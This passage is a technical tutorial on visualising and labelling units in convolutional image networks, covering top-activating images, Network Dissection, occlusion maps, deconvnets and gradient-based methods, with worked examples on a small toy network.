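Ranking images by the largest value in the map favours images with one strong response, wherever it is. Some researchers use the mean of the map instead, which favours patterns that fill the image. Suppose one image's 13 by 13 map has a single entry of 50 and zeros elsewhere, and another image's map has 10 at all 169 positions. The first image ranks higher by maximum (50 against 10) but lower by mean (0.3 against 10).

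Keeping only one patch per image prevents a single photograph from filling several of the top nine places. Neighbouring receptive fields in the fifth layer overlap almost entirely, so without this rule all nine patches could be nearly identical crops of one face.

Another choice is between training and held-out images. Training sets are usually much larger, so they are more likely to contain an image that strongly activates the unit. But training may have fitted the weights to particular images, and a strong response to one of those is weak evidence of how the unit responds to new images. Held-out images avoid this problem.

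Large collections also contain copies of the same picture. In *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) searched ImageNet for copies of the 4,952 test images in PASCAL VOC 2007, an object-detection benchmark. They found 31 by matching identification numbers from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They found the same 31 and seven more by comparing compact descriptions of the images, computed from versions shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The copies differed slightly in compression, resolution or cropping. The researchers were checking for overlap between training and test data, but a similar comparison can remove duplicates from a unit's top images.

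### Ranking ten million regions

The same paper introduced R-CNN, an object detector. R-CNN picks out about 2,000 regions of a photograph that might contain an object, stretches each to 227 by 227 pixels, and runs it through a version of AlexNet. Girshick and colleagues treated a single unit of this network as if it were itself an object detector. They computed the unit's activation on about 10 million held-out regions and sorted the regions from highest to lowest activation. Many regions of one photograph overlap, so they applied non-maximum suppression, which removes any region that overlaps too much with a higher-ranked one. They then displayed the top 16 regions, or the top 24 in an appendix.

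The units came from the pooled output of the fifth convolutional layer, where each unit's receptive field is 195 pixels wide. Because R-CNN stretches every region to the same size, a distant face and a close one can both fill that field. If whole photographs were ranked instead, faces of the right size would tend to score higher.

Some units' top regions showed people, text, red blobs or shiny highlights. One unit responded to both dog faces and arrays of dots. Girshick and colleagues did not average a unit's top regions, because separate crops keep such different patterns visible. They concluded that the layer combines a few units tuned to particular classes with a more distributed representation of shape, texture, colour and material. However, they judged this by eye from six of the layer's 256 units, which they chose as a representative sample, and another 20 shown in the appendix.

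### Finding the part of the patch that matters

A receptive field of 195 pixels covers most of a 227-pixel image, so cropping the image to it hardly narrows down what caused the response. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) measured the region that drives a unit by covering small parts of the image.

They compared two networks with AlexNet's architecture, one trained to classify ImageNet's objects and the other to classify 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries, from the Places dataset. They ran about 200,000 images through both networks, half centred on objects and half on scenes, and kept the images that activated each unit most. They then made about 5,000 copies of each of these images, moving an 11-by-11 patch of random pixels three pixels at a time so that it covered a different place in each copy.

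The change in the unit's activation at each patch position gives a "discrepancy map". A large change means the covered pixels mattered. Each map was shifted to put the unit's maximum at the centre, and the maps were then averaged over the top images. The table gives the average widths in pixels.

| Layer | Theoretical field | Measured, scene network | Measured, object network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling 1 | 19 | 17.8 | 17.9 |
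| Pooling 2 | 67 | 37.4 | 36.7 |
| Convolution 3 | 99 | 52.1 | 51.1 |
| Convolution 4 | 131 | 60.0 | 60.4 |
| Pooling 5 | 195 | 72.0 | 70.3 |

In the scene network's last row, the measured region has only about 14% of the theoretical field's area. This agrees with the first section's argument that pixels near the edge of a field have little influence. The widths also varied considerably between units, with a spread of about 20 pixels in that row.

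The occluder is even more useful for deeper networks. *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes a tool that initially located a unit's pattern from its position in the activation map alone. This failed for the upper layers of ResNet-101, where a large part of the image influences every unit, so the tool uses discrepancy maps for those layers.

However, the cover itself can also change the activation. In the small network from the first section, the top unit's activation is 2 for the input (0, 2, 3, 1, 0). Covering the first pixel with black (0) changes nothing, but covering it with white (3) raises the activation to 4. Covering the fourth pixel with black also raises it to 4, because this makes the fall in brightness steeper. Using random pixels as the cover at least avoids relying on one colour. A small cover can also miss a cause that appears twice. If either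 eye of a face is enough to excite a unit, hiding one eye has little effect.

### Asking people to name the pattern

Zhou and colleagues then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to name what each unit responded to. A worker saw the unit's top 60 images, cropped to the region that activated the unit, and wrote a word or phrase for their common theme. The worker then marked the images that did not fit and placed the theme in one of six categories, from simple elements and colours up to whole scenes. Three of the images shown were deliberate mismatches, which workers had to mark before they could submit an answer.

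The share of images that fit the theme is the unit's precision. About 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%. Early layers had more units for colours and simple elements, and later layers had more for objects and scenes. In the last pooling layer of the scene network, 15 units responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, each responding most strongly to a different type of lamp. Of the 256 units in that layer, 115 did not detect objects. The training labels named only scenes, so the network had learned to detect objects without object labels.

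The precision figures measure agreement within 60 images out of 200,000, or 0.03%. They do not measure how many other lamps fail to excite a "lamp" unit, or how often the unit responds moderately to something else.

### Scoring a unit against labelled concepts

It would take people a very long time to label every unit of a large network. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced them with a dataset called Broden, whose images carry labels for 1,197 concepts. These include objects, parts, materials and colours, mostly marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, the program does the following:

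1. Compute the activation map for every image in Broden.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, counting all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and mark the pixels above the threshold. The marked pixels are the unit's mask.
4. Compare the masks with each concept's labelled pixels over the whole dataset.

The score is the intersection over union:

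IoU = (pixels in both the mask and the concept) / (pixels in at least one of them)

Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector if its best score exceeds 0.04, and label it with the highest-scoring concept. This threshold is low. If a unit's masks cover 5,000 pixels, lamps cover 8,000, and 1,000 pixels are in both, the score is 1,000/12,000 = 0.083, so the unit counts as a lamp detector even though 80% of its mask area lies outside lamps. They report that changing the threshold changes the number of detectors but not how the networks rank.

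The fixed threshold also limits the score for common concepts. A mask covers roughly 0.5% of all pixels, so if a colour covers 20%, even a unit that responds only to that colour cannot score above about 0.5/20 = 0.025, and it fails the test.

To check the labels, raters looked at 15 top patches per unit and judged whether a phrase described most of them. The test used an AlexNet trained on scenes and included only units for which people had already agreed on a description. Some phrases came from the program and others from people.

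| Convolutional layer | Units with an agreed description | Human labels accepted | Program's labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the study, breaks these figures down by type of concept. In the fifth layer, raters accepted 75% of the program's labels for object units. For texture units, they accepted only 39% of the program's labels, compared with 96% of the human labels. One cause of such failures is that Broden has no name for some units' patterns, so those units cannot score well.

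The score has the advantage of using every image in the dataset, including those where the concept appears but the unit's activation is low. For example, in the longer version, a random combination of units produced top patches that consistently looked like heads, but it overlapped less with the labelled heads than the best single unit did.

Raters and the program sometimes labelled the same patches differently. For one fourth-layer unit, raters wrote "windows" while the program gave a chequered texture as the label. Windows often have a chequered pattern, so it is impossible to tell from the patches alone which label is right.

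### Why top images can mislead

Any ranking of images by activation is ambiguous about which feature of an image the unit responds to. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, gives the example of a bird on a branch, where the unit could be responding to either. More pictures help only if they show the two separately, which few will if nearly all the birds in the dataset sit on branches.

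According to the same survey, the usual nine images may show only one of several patterns that strongly activate a unit. Zeiler and Fergus popularised this number by displaying nine patches per unit. Nine images are 0.018% of the 50,000 in ImageNet's validation set, and a pattern that produces slightly weaker responses may never appear among them.

*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) reports that unit 136, in one of the last layers of ResNet-50, responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and at lower activations to dogs and similar animals. A unit's top images depend heavily on the dataset, so in a collection without snow, the same ranking would probably make unit 136 look like a dog detector. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) points out that neuroscientists have a similar problem when they test a neuron with only hundreds or thousands of pictures.

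To measure how much the top images leave out, Oikarinen and Weng set each unit of ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded how the network's output changed for every validation image. They combined the changes in accuracy and loss (the error that training minimises) into one number per image, then added up the absolute values of these numbers, starting with the images that activated the unit most.

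| Most strongly activating images | Average share of the unit's total effect |
|---|---|
| 15 (0.03%) | 0.258% |
| 100 (0.2%) | 1.52% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 10.2% |
| 5,000 (10%) | 31.4% |
| 25,000 (50%) | 77.5% |

Each of the top 15 images contributes about nine times as much as an average image, but there are so few of them that their combined contribution is tiny. The calculation ignores whether a change helps or harms, so thousands of small, meaningless disturbances can add up to a large share. It shows that top images account for little of a unit's influence, but it does not show that the rest has an identifiable cause.

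*CLIP-Dissect* (2022) labels units using a model trained on images and text. Its labels fit random samples from a unit's top 0.1% of images fairly well, but samples from the top 1% and 5% contained quite different things, only loosely related to the label. Colour labels fit these wider samples better than other labels did.

Part of this drift occurs because the dataset has few images of each class. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images in 1,000 classes, or about 50 per class, so if a unit detects one class perfectly, images of that class fill only the top 0.1% of its ranking. The next images have to show something else, even if they barely activate the unit. A display should therefore give each image's activation as well as its rank.

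### Sampling from the whole range

One remedy is to divide the range of activations into bands and show a random sample of images from each. If a unit's activations run from 0 to 50, five images from each band of width 10 would show both what activates the unit most strongly and what activates it half as strongly. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) demonstrates the benefit on a network with a known bias, where images from the middle of an output unit's range revealed the bias but the images that activated it most strongly did not.

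Another approach is to sample images at random, favouring those with strong activations. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes weighting each image in proportion to e^(βs), where s is its activation and β sets how strongly high activations are favoured. With β = 0.1, an image with an activation of 50 is about 7.4 times as likely to appear as an equally common one with an activation of 30. The paper argues that a strict cut-off tends to fill the sample with images just above it, so a small change in the cut-off can replace many of them. It demonstrates this on a two-dimensional toy model, but its main experiments are on learned features of a newer vision model rather than single convolutional units.

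A wider sample is harder to summarise in one word. Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a unit as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts. One description begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. To predict the unit's activation on an image, a program multiplies each weight by the probability that the concept is present and adds the results.

The description can then be tested on images that played no part in choosing the concepts. Oikarinen and Weng use a separate model to estimate the probabilities for these images, because a single model could make the same error about a concept twice and still produce a good score. The program compares the predicted activations with the real ones. In a version of the test that replaces the unit's actual activations with the predictions, they report scores more than three times as high as those of earlier methods, which give each unit a single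 description.

### Testing a description with new images

If the bird and the branch always occur together, edited images can separate their effects on the unit, but predicting activations on ordinary photographs cannot. We could paint out the branch, then restore it and paint out the bird, and see which change lowers the activation.

Zhou and colleagues did something similar for the class scores of their scene network. They repeatedly removed the segment of a photograph whose removal least reduced the score for the correct class, until the network misclassified the scene. In photographs of bedrooms, the bed remained at the end in 87% of cases, the wall in 28% and the window in 21%. The same procedure would work with a hidden unit's activation in place of the class score.

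Generated images allow more freedom. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, use them to test descriptions automatically, in three stages:

1. Select the units with a clear preference. A unit qualifies if its 99th-percentile activation is more than 10 times its median. The program keeps its top 20 images.
2. Crop these images to the region that excites the unit and group similar crops together. For each group, choose the two best-matching phrases from a fixed list.
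3. Give each phrase to a text-to-image generator, run the resulting pictures through the network, and count how many activate the unit more strongly than 99% of the original photographs do.

The activation rate is the share of pictures that pass in the last stage. For unit 162 in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-18, the top images showed small round whiskers and a curly, dense coat, which suggested that both mattered. Pictures of the whiskers had an activation rate of 0.26, and pictures of the coat had a rate of 0.98, so the coat was probably the feature that mattered.

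Across the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, the average activation rate was 86.29%, compared with 57.91% for CLIP-Dissect and 45.01% for Network Dissection. However, the 86.29% covers only the phrases left after the program's verification stage discarded those with below-average rates. Without that stage, the average was 72.87%, so nearly half of the lead over CLIP-Dissect seems to come from rejecting weak descriptions rather than finding better ones. Rejecting them is still useful because a wrong label can be worse than no label.

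The test also depends on the generator. The average rate was 75.45% for a network trained on satellite photographs and 84.40% for one trained on ordinary scenes. The generated pictures differed visibly from real aerial views in perspective and texture, so a low rate could result from either a wrong description or an unsuitable picture.

A high activation rate can also mislead, because it includes no comparison with pictures of other things. For example, a request for a curly coat will probably produce a whole dog, and a unit that responds to any dog would pass. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) makes this comparison by reporting, for each label, the share of matching images that activate the unit to at least 80% of its maximum and the same share for all other images in the test. For the curly coat, the most informative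 comparison images would be dogs with straight hair and curly things that are not dogs, such as a woollen rug.

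## Deconvolutional networks

A top-activating patch for a fifth-layer unit can be 139 pixels wide, and the patch alone doesn't show which of those pixels raised the activation. To narrow them down, Zeiler and Fergus attach a second network, called a deconvolutional network or deconvnet, to the trained one. It runs in the opposite direction, from the unit's activation down to the pixels, and outputs an image the same size as the input that is blank outside the unit's receptive field.

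### From one activation to the pixels

The procedure begins with an ordinary forward pass:

1. Run a photograph through the trained network and store the switches at every max-pooling layer.
2. Choose one activation and set all the others in its layer to zero, including those of the same unit at other positions.
3. Unpool: put each value back at the position that its switch records, and fill the rest of the pooling region with zeros.
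4. Rectify: set negative values to zero.
5. Filter: apply the layer's own filters in transposed form, which gives a signal for each channel of the layer below.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each lower layer until the signal reaches the pixels, leaving out step 3 where a layer has no pooling.

A transposed filter spreads one number over a patch, instead of reducing a patch to one number as an ordinary filter does. It multiplies the number by each weight and adds the results to any values already there from neighbouring positions. In practice, this means flipping each filter vertically and horizontally and then convolving as usual.

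Despite the name "deconvolution", applying the transposed filter doesn't undo the convolution. In the small network of the first section, filter a turns the row (0, 2, 3, 1, 0) into the responses (−2, −1, 2, 1). Applying the transposed filter to those responses gives (−2, 1, 3, −1, −1), not the original row. In the 2014 version of their paper, Zeiler and Fergus describe the step as only approximately inverting the convolution.

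A deconvnet applies a ReLU to the reconstructed signal because the outputs of the forward ReLU are never negative, and a valid reconstruction of them should not be either. This second ReLU acts only on the signal coming down and ignores whether the ReLU at the same place was active during the forward pass. Apart from this difference and the deconvnet's omission of contrast normalisation, the procedure matches ordinary backpropagation, as *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) also established.

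Zeiler and Fergus tried blocking the signal wherever the forward ReLU had been inactive, but they report in a footnote that the pictures were "significantly less clear". A clearer picture doesn't necessarily show more accurately what the unit responded to.

### An earlier model that had to learn

The deconvnet took its name and most of its parts from a kind of network that learned from images without labels. *Deconvolutional Networks* (Zeiler, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) built images from learned patterns, with a constraint that kept the number of active patterns small. *Adaptive Deconvolutional Networks for Mid and High Level Feature Learning* (Zeiler, Taylor and Fergus, 2011) added max pooling and switches.

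The 2011 model has no forward pass that computes its feature maps directly. Instead, a program searches for the maps z that minimise

(λ/2)·‖ŷ − y‖² + Σ|z|,

where y is the image and ŷ is the image rebuilt from the maps by unpooling and filtering. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt image, and the second pushes most entries of the maps to zero. The constant λ sets the balance between them. For a new image, the search takes ten rounds of adjustment in each layer. Training alternates between adjusting the maps and adjusting the filters, and Zeiler and colleagues trained four layers in this way on 3,060 images.

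In deconvolutional networks, single activations were already projected down to the pixels, to show what the filters had learned and to supply a classifier with image parts. In one photograph of a woman, the second-strongest activation in the fourth layer projected to her left eye, mouth and left shoulder, and the third-strongest projected to her hair.

In his doctoral thesis, *Hierarchical Convolutional Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, Zeiler (2014) explains why he gave up this approach for recognition. Storing the feature maps and pooling positions for millions of images took too much memory, and AlexNet had just shown how well a supervised convolutional network could do. Switching to convolutional networks was easy because the forward pass of one kind of network is the backward pass of the other. A deconvnet attached to a trained convolutional network needs no training or search, because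 it uses that network's filters and the switches from its forward pass.

### The small network in reverse

For the input (0, 2, 3, 1, 0), the top unit of the small network has an activation of 2. Zeiler and Fergus start from the activation, but we can start from a signal of 1, which only halves every number in the picture.

The top unit's weights turn this signal into (1, 2, −1, −1) for the four pooled values, and rectifying gives (1, 2, 0, 0). The small network applies its ReLU after pooling, so we rectify before unpooling. The order doesn't affect the result, because unpooling only moves values and adds zeros.

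| Pooled value | Forward activation | Signal from above | After rectifying | Switch | Added to the five pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | (0, 1, −1, 0, 0) |
| a2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | (0, 0, 2, −2, 0) |
| b1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | nothing |
| b2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 4 | nothing |

The two patterns add up to (0, 1, 1, −2, 0). With zero shown as mid-grey, the second and third pixels are light and the fourth is dark.

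The picture correctly includes the fall in brightness between the third and fourth pixels, which excited the unit. It also includes the pattern of detector a1, a fall between the second and third pixels, although a1 did not fire and brightness rises there, from 2 to 3. The picture does not show the effect of b1, which lowered the activation by 2.

Zeiler and Fergus write that a projection shows structures weighted by their contribution to the activation. In this example, the contributions were 0, 4, −2 and 0, but the weights in the projection are 1, 2, 0 and 0. The downward signal is multiplied by the weights between layers but never by the lower units' activations, so an inactive unit with a large positive weight still appears.

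This can mislead someone who reads the picture pixel by pixel. Raising the second pixel from 2 to 3 lowers the activation from 2 to 1, because it strengthens the rise that b1 detects. Yet the pixel is light in the picture, which suggests that brightening it would raise the activation. The method doesn't rule out such errors, but they are probably smaller for the strongest activations in a dataset, since a unit can hardly reach a very high value unless most of its strongly positive inputs are active.

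### Nine projections per unit

To show what the units of a trained network respond to, Zeiler and Fergus took a random subset of units from layers 2 to 5 and found each unit's nine strongest activations on the ImageNet validation photographs. They projected each activation separately and displayed the nine projections beside the corresponding image patches.

Units in the second layer responded to corners and other combinations of edges and colours. Those in the third responded to textures, such as mesh patterns, and to text. The fourth layer was more class-specific, with units for dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth had units for whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in quite different poses. Zeiler shows a similar progression in a network with a different first layer and more channels in the higher layers. Its third layer had a unit for grilles, its fourth had one for children's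 faces and another for the noses of bears and koalas, and its fifth had one for keyboards.

The most persuasive case is a fifth-layer unit whose nine patches seemed to have little in common. The foreground objects differed, but the projections showed the grass in the background, which suggested that the unit was responding to grass. A viewer of the patches alone might well have missed this, since top-activating images leave such ambiguities open, as with the bird and the branch. Covering the grass and measuring the unit again would have tested this interpretation, but Zeiler and Fergus do not report doing so for this unit.

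They also treat the differences between a unit's nine projections as evidence of its invariance. Nine projections of dogs in different poses show that the unit responds to all nine, but not how far a dog can turn before the response drops or which other poses fail to excite the unit.

In a separate experiment, Zeiler and Fergus measured invariance more directly, though for whole layers rather than single units. They shifted, enlarged and rotated five photographs by varying amounts and computed the Euclidean distance between a layer's activations before and after each change. Small changes to the image had a large effect on the first layer and a much smaller one on the seventh, where the distance grew roughly in proportion to the shift or enlargement. The probability of the correct class was stable when the image was shifted or enlarged, but generally not when it was rotated. The exception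 was an entertainment centre, which has rotational symmetry.

Zeiler and Fergus also used the projections to see how features developed during training. They took a random subset of units and projected each unit's strongest activation over the whole training set at eight points from the first epoch (one pass through the training photographs) to the 64th. The lower layers settled within a few epochs, while the upper layers developed only after 40 to 50. They concluded that such networks need to train until they have fully converged. Theirs trained for 70 epochs, which took about 12 days on one GPU.

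Some of the pictures changed abruptly from one epoch to the next because a different photograph had become the one that activated the unit most strongly. A small change in the weights can cause this, so an abrupt change in the picture is not good evidence of an abrupt change in the unit.

### Repairing AlexNet

Zeiler and Fergus used pictures of the first two layers to look for faults in network designs. The first fault they found was that a few first-layer filters, and one in particular, dominated the rest during the training of their own network. They dealt with this by scaling down any filter whose weights had a root mean square above 0.1, so that it equalled 0.1.

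Zeiler and Fergus found two faults in AlexNet. Its first-layer filters were a mixture of very fine and very coarse patterns, with little in between. Its second-layer projections contained aliasing artefacts, which they traced to the first layer's stride of 4 pixels.

Aliasing occurs when a program samples a pattern too sparsely. Suppose a photograph has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, and a filter responds to them at every fourth pixel. Each sample falls four-fifths of a cycle after the one before, which is indistinguishable from one-fifth of a cycle behind it. The sampled responses repeat only after 20 pixels, so the next layer receives the same input as it would from a much coarser pattern. With a stride of 2, the samples are two-fifths of a cycle apart, which is close enough to recover the true spacing.

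Zeiler and Fergus reduced the first-layer filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and the stride from 4 to 2. The new second-layer projections looked cleaner and lacked the artefacts, and fewer first-layer filters were "dead". On the validation photographs, the top-1 error (the share for which the highest-scoring class was wrong) fell from 40.5% for their copy of AlexNet to 38.4%. The top-5 error (the share for which the correct class was not among the five highest-scoring ones) fell from 18.1% to 16.5%.

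This improvement is real, but it supports the visualisation less strongly than it seems to. Zeiler reports almost the same gain from a network that kept AlexNet's first layer, with its 11 by 11 filters and stride of 4, but had more channels in layers 3 to 5. Zeiler and Fergus also trained a network with both changes. All figures are for single networks.

| First-layer filters and stride | Channels in layers 3, 4 and 5 | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
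|---|---|---|---|
| 11 by 11, stride 4 | 384, 384, 256 | 40.5% | 18.1% |
| 7 by 7, stride 2 | 384, 384, 256 | 38.4% | 16.5% |
| 11 by 11, stride 4 | 512, 1,024, 512 | 38.3% | 16.4% |
| 7 by 7, stride 2 | 512, 1,024, 512 | 37.5% | 16.0% |

Adding channels worked just as well, although nothing in the projections suggested it. With the extra channels, the new first layer reduced the top-1 error by only 0.8 percentage points and the top-5 error by 0.4. Differences this small could be partly due to chance, since each row gives the result of one trained network.

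The second row doesn't isolate the effect of the repair either, because Zeiler and Fergus also used a stride of 2 in the second layer and connected all the channels in layers 3 to 5. AlexNet had left out some of those connections because it was split across two GPUs. The lack of medium-scale patterns was visible in the first-layer filters, which anyone can display without a deconvnet, so only the diagnosis of aliasing depended on the new method.

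In the method's favour, the change it suggested, repairing the first layer, took less computation than widening the later layers. The extra channels increase the number of weights in layers 3 to 5 from about 3.1 million to 10.6 million, and Zeiler reports that his wider network took about 24 days to train, twice as long as the network with the repaired first layer. The pictures evidently helped two experts who were looking for a better design, but that is weaker than showing that a projection accurately represents what a unit responds to.

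### Covering the region in the picture

To test the accuracy of their projections more directly, Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across a photograph. At each position, they added up the activations in the fifth-layer map that had responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph. The total dropped sharply when the square covered the region that appeared in the projection. They take this result to validate their other projections as well.

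The published test covers three photographs: a Pomeranian, a car wheel and an Afghan hound. For the Pomeranian, the projection showed the dog's face, and covering the face lowered both the unit's activation and the probability of the correct class. This is good evidence that the projection showed the part of the photograph that activated the unit.

The occlusion test is weaker evidence for the details of the projections. The projections exaggerate the eyes and noses of dogs, but a grey square large enough to hide a face cannot confirm that these parts mattered more than the fur. A method that copied the pixels from the right region of the photograph would pass the same test.

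The other two photographs show that a projection for one unit may not explain the network's decision. In the car picture, the strongest fifth-layer unit responded to text on the car, but the class probability depended most on the wheel. In the picture of the Afghan hound, the strongest unit responded to faces, while the class probability depended on the dog. Zeiler and Fergus acknowledge that their method shows a single activation, not the joint activity of a layer, which determines the class scores.

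### What the switches contribute

In the small network, the input (0, 2, 3, 3, 1) gives the same activation as (0, 2, 3, 1, 0) but moves the switch for a2 one position to the right. The rectified signals are still (1, 2, 0, 0), because they depend only on the top unit's weights. But the picture becomes (0, 1, −1, 2, −2), with the strongest light and dark pair one pixel further to the right.

Once we have chosen an activation, the photograph can affect its projection only through the switches and the overall scale. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, the first pooling layer has 55 × 55 × 96 = 290,400 switches for each photograph, and the second has 13 × 13 × 256 = 43,264. Each switch selects one of up to nine positions. The photograph determines these positions, rather than the unit, and critics later argued that it also determines much of a projection's fine detail.

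Zeiler and colleagues had already tested replacements for the switches, the positions recorded during pooling, in their 2011 model. They rebuilt images from the 25 strongest activations in a layer. Spreading each value evenly over its pooling region blurred the result, and placing it at the centre of the region made the edges jagged and displaced.

The blur comes from dividing each signal equally between the two positions of its pooling region. In the small network, this changes the picture for (0, 2, 3, 1, 0) to (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0, −1). A gradual fall over the whole row largely replaces the sharp fall from the third pixel to the fourth.

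*Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) applied a deconvnet to a trained convolutional network some months before the better-known *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. It projected the network's third-layer activations for a photograph of a horse back into pixel space. The resulting image contained many of the photograph's edges when the network used max pooling, but had no discernible structure when it used average pooling.

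The researchers also chose the switches at random. When positions with stronger activations were more likely to be chosen, the picture resembled the max-pooling one, with small local distortions. When all positions in a region were equally likely, almost all the structure disappeared, especially when the random choices were in the lower layers. The filters were the same in both cases, so the recognisable horse depended on the switches. However, these pictures combined the activations of a whole layer, and a projection of one activation may not lose its structure in the same way.

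The method is therefore a poor fit for networks with little or no max pooling. ResNet-50, for example, has a single max-pooling layer near the input and shrinks its later maps with larger strides. A deconvnet has no record of where the important responses were in those later steps.

### Pictures without switches

A network without max pooling gives the same deconvnet picture of a unit for every photograph, apart from the picture's scale, so the picture can be drawn without a photograph. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) tried this in *Striving for Simplicity*, on an ImageNet classifier they had built entirely from convolutional layers. Its top-1 error on the validation photographs was 41.2%, close to AlexNet's, and it had less than a sixth of AlexNet's weights.

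They produced one picture for each unit in the first three layers. Gabor-like edge filters appear in AlexNet's first layer, but in this network they appeared only in the third. Both networks have 11 by 11 filters with a stride of 4 in the first layer, so filter size alone doesn't explain the difference.

The network's design may partly explain this. Its second layer has 1 by 1 filters, which mix the first layer's channels at each position without using neighbouring positions. The third layer has 3 by 3 filters, and the receptive field of a third-layer unit is only 11 + 2 × 4 = 19 pixels across. The three layers therefore cover a region not much larger than a single AlexNet filter, and the network can divide edge detection among them.

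For a second-layer unit in this network, the picture is the weighted sum of first-layer filters that researchers had used for deep belief networks, except that it keeps all the positive weights and none of the negative ones. With weights v₁, v₂ and so on to the filters w₁, w₂ and so on, it is

max(v₁, 0)·w₁ + max(v₂, 0)·w₂ + max(v₃, 0)·w₃ + …

Like the older sum, it can combine filters that no photograph activates at the same time.

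Springenberg and colleagues found that the deconvnet no longer produced sharp, recognisable structure in higher layers. They argued that a single pattern can represent what activates a lower unit because lower units are not very invariant, but that a higher unit responds to many different images, which no single pattern can represent. They concluded that a reasonable picture of a higher unit has to depend on a particular photograph.

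Suppose that a unit has a weight of 1 to each of two filters at the same position, a = (1, −1) and b = (−1, 1), with a ReLU after each filter. The unit responds to any edge there, whether brightness falls or rises, but its deconvnet picture is (1, −1) + (−1, 1) = (0, 0), which is blank. Running a photograph through the network first would still give a blank picture. Only one of the two filters can be active at that position, but the deconvnet ignores which ReLUs were active in the forward pass.

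## Backpropagation and guided backpropagation

The deconvnet produces a blank picture for a unit that responds to an edge in either direction. Ordinary backpropagation avoids this because it passes the signal back only through ReLUs that were active in the forward pass. If brightness falls in the photograph, only filter a is active and the picture is (1, −1), and if brightness rises, only filter b is active and the picture is (−1, 1).

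### The gradient map

A unit's gradient map shows the derivative of its activation with respect to each pixel. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* introduces such maps for class scores, starting from a linear model. If a score were simply w·I + b, where I is the image, the size of each weight in w would show how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but near a given image I₀ we can approximate a unit's activation f by

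f(I) ≈ f(I₀) + w·(I − I₀),

where w is the gradient of f at I₀.

In a network of ReLUs and max pooling, this formula is exact for small enough changes. For the input (0, 2, 3, 1, 0) to the small network, only a2 and b1 are active, so the top unit's activation is

2(x₃ − x₄) − (x₂ − x₁) = x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃ − 2x₄.

The gradient map, (1, −1, 2, −2, 0), lists the coefficients of this formula. It correctly predicts that lowering the fourth pixel from 1 to 0 will raise the activation from 2 to 4. But raising the pixel from 1 to 3 also raises the activation to 4, instead of lowering it to −2 as the map predicts, because the switch for a2 moves to the fall between the fourth and fifth pixels.

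A zero in the map can mislead in the same way. The fifth pixel has a gradient of 0, but raising the pixel's value from 0 to 3 activates b2 and lowers the activation from 2 to 0.

The formula may hold only in a very small region. With the fourth pixel at 1.4, the map is still (1, −1, 2, −2, 0), but at 1.6 it is (1, −1, 0, 2, −2). In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found similar jumps in Inception v3. They changed a photograph so slightly that the first and last versions looked identical, and tracked the derivative of the class score with respect to one pixel. The derivative fluctuated strongly, although the network classified every version correctly.

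Smilkov and colleagues suggest that these fluctuations cause much of the speckle in gradient maps. To reduce it, they add random noise to the photograph, compute the gradient map, repeat this about 50 times and average the maps. Averaging the two maps above gives (1, −1, 1, 0, −1), where the fourth pixel's conflicting values cancel. They present their explanation of the speckle as a conjecture and accept that a speckled map might describe the network faithfully.

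Gradient maps carry information about where objects are. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* uses them to locate objects in photographs, with a network trained only on image labels. The method takes the pixels with the top 5% of values in the map as examples of the object's colours and those with the bottom 30% as examples of the background's. A colour-segmentation algorithm then outlines the object. The method's top-5 error in ImageNet's 2013 localisation challenge was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner. This is good evidence that large gradients tend to fall on the object, although the segmentation algorithm also contributed to the result.

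### Where the deconvnet and backpropagation differ

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* also compares backpropagation with the deconvnet, one operation at a time. Both use the flipped filter at convolutions and send the signal to the position stored in the switch at max pooling. They differ only at the ReLU. Backpropagation sets the signal to zero wherever the ReLU's input in the forward pass was not positive, whereas the deconvnet does so wherever the signal coming down is itself negative.

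The paper concludes that gradient methods generalise the deconvnet, because backpropagation can start from any layer, including a fully connected one. Gradient methods do apply to more layers, but neither method's ReLU rule is a special case of the other's.

Springenberg and colleagues combined the two rules in 2014 and named the result guided backpropagation, because the signal from the higher layers helps to guide the backward pass. Let x be the value that entered the ReLU in the forward pass and R the signal that arrives from above. Write 1[…] for a factor that is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it does not. The ReLU then passes down

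- gradient: 1[x > 0] · R
- deconvnet: 1[R > 0] · R
- guided backpropagation: 1[x > 0] · 1[R > 0] · R

The small network happens to contain each combination of signs once.

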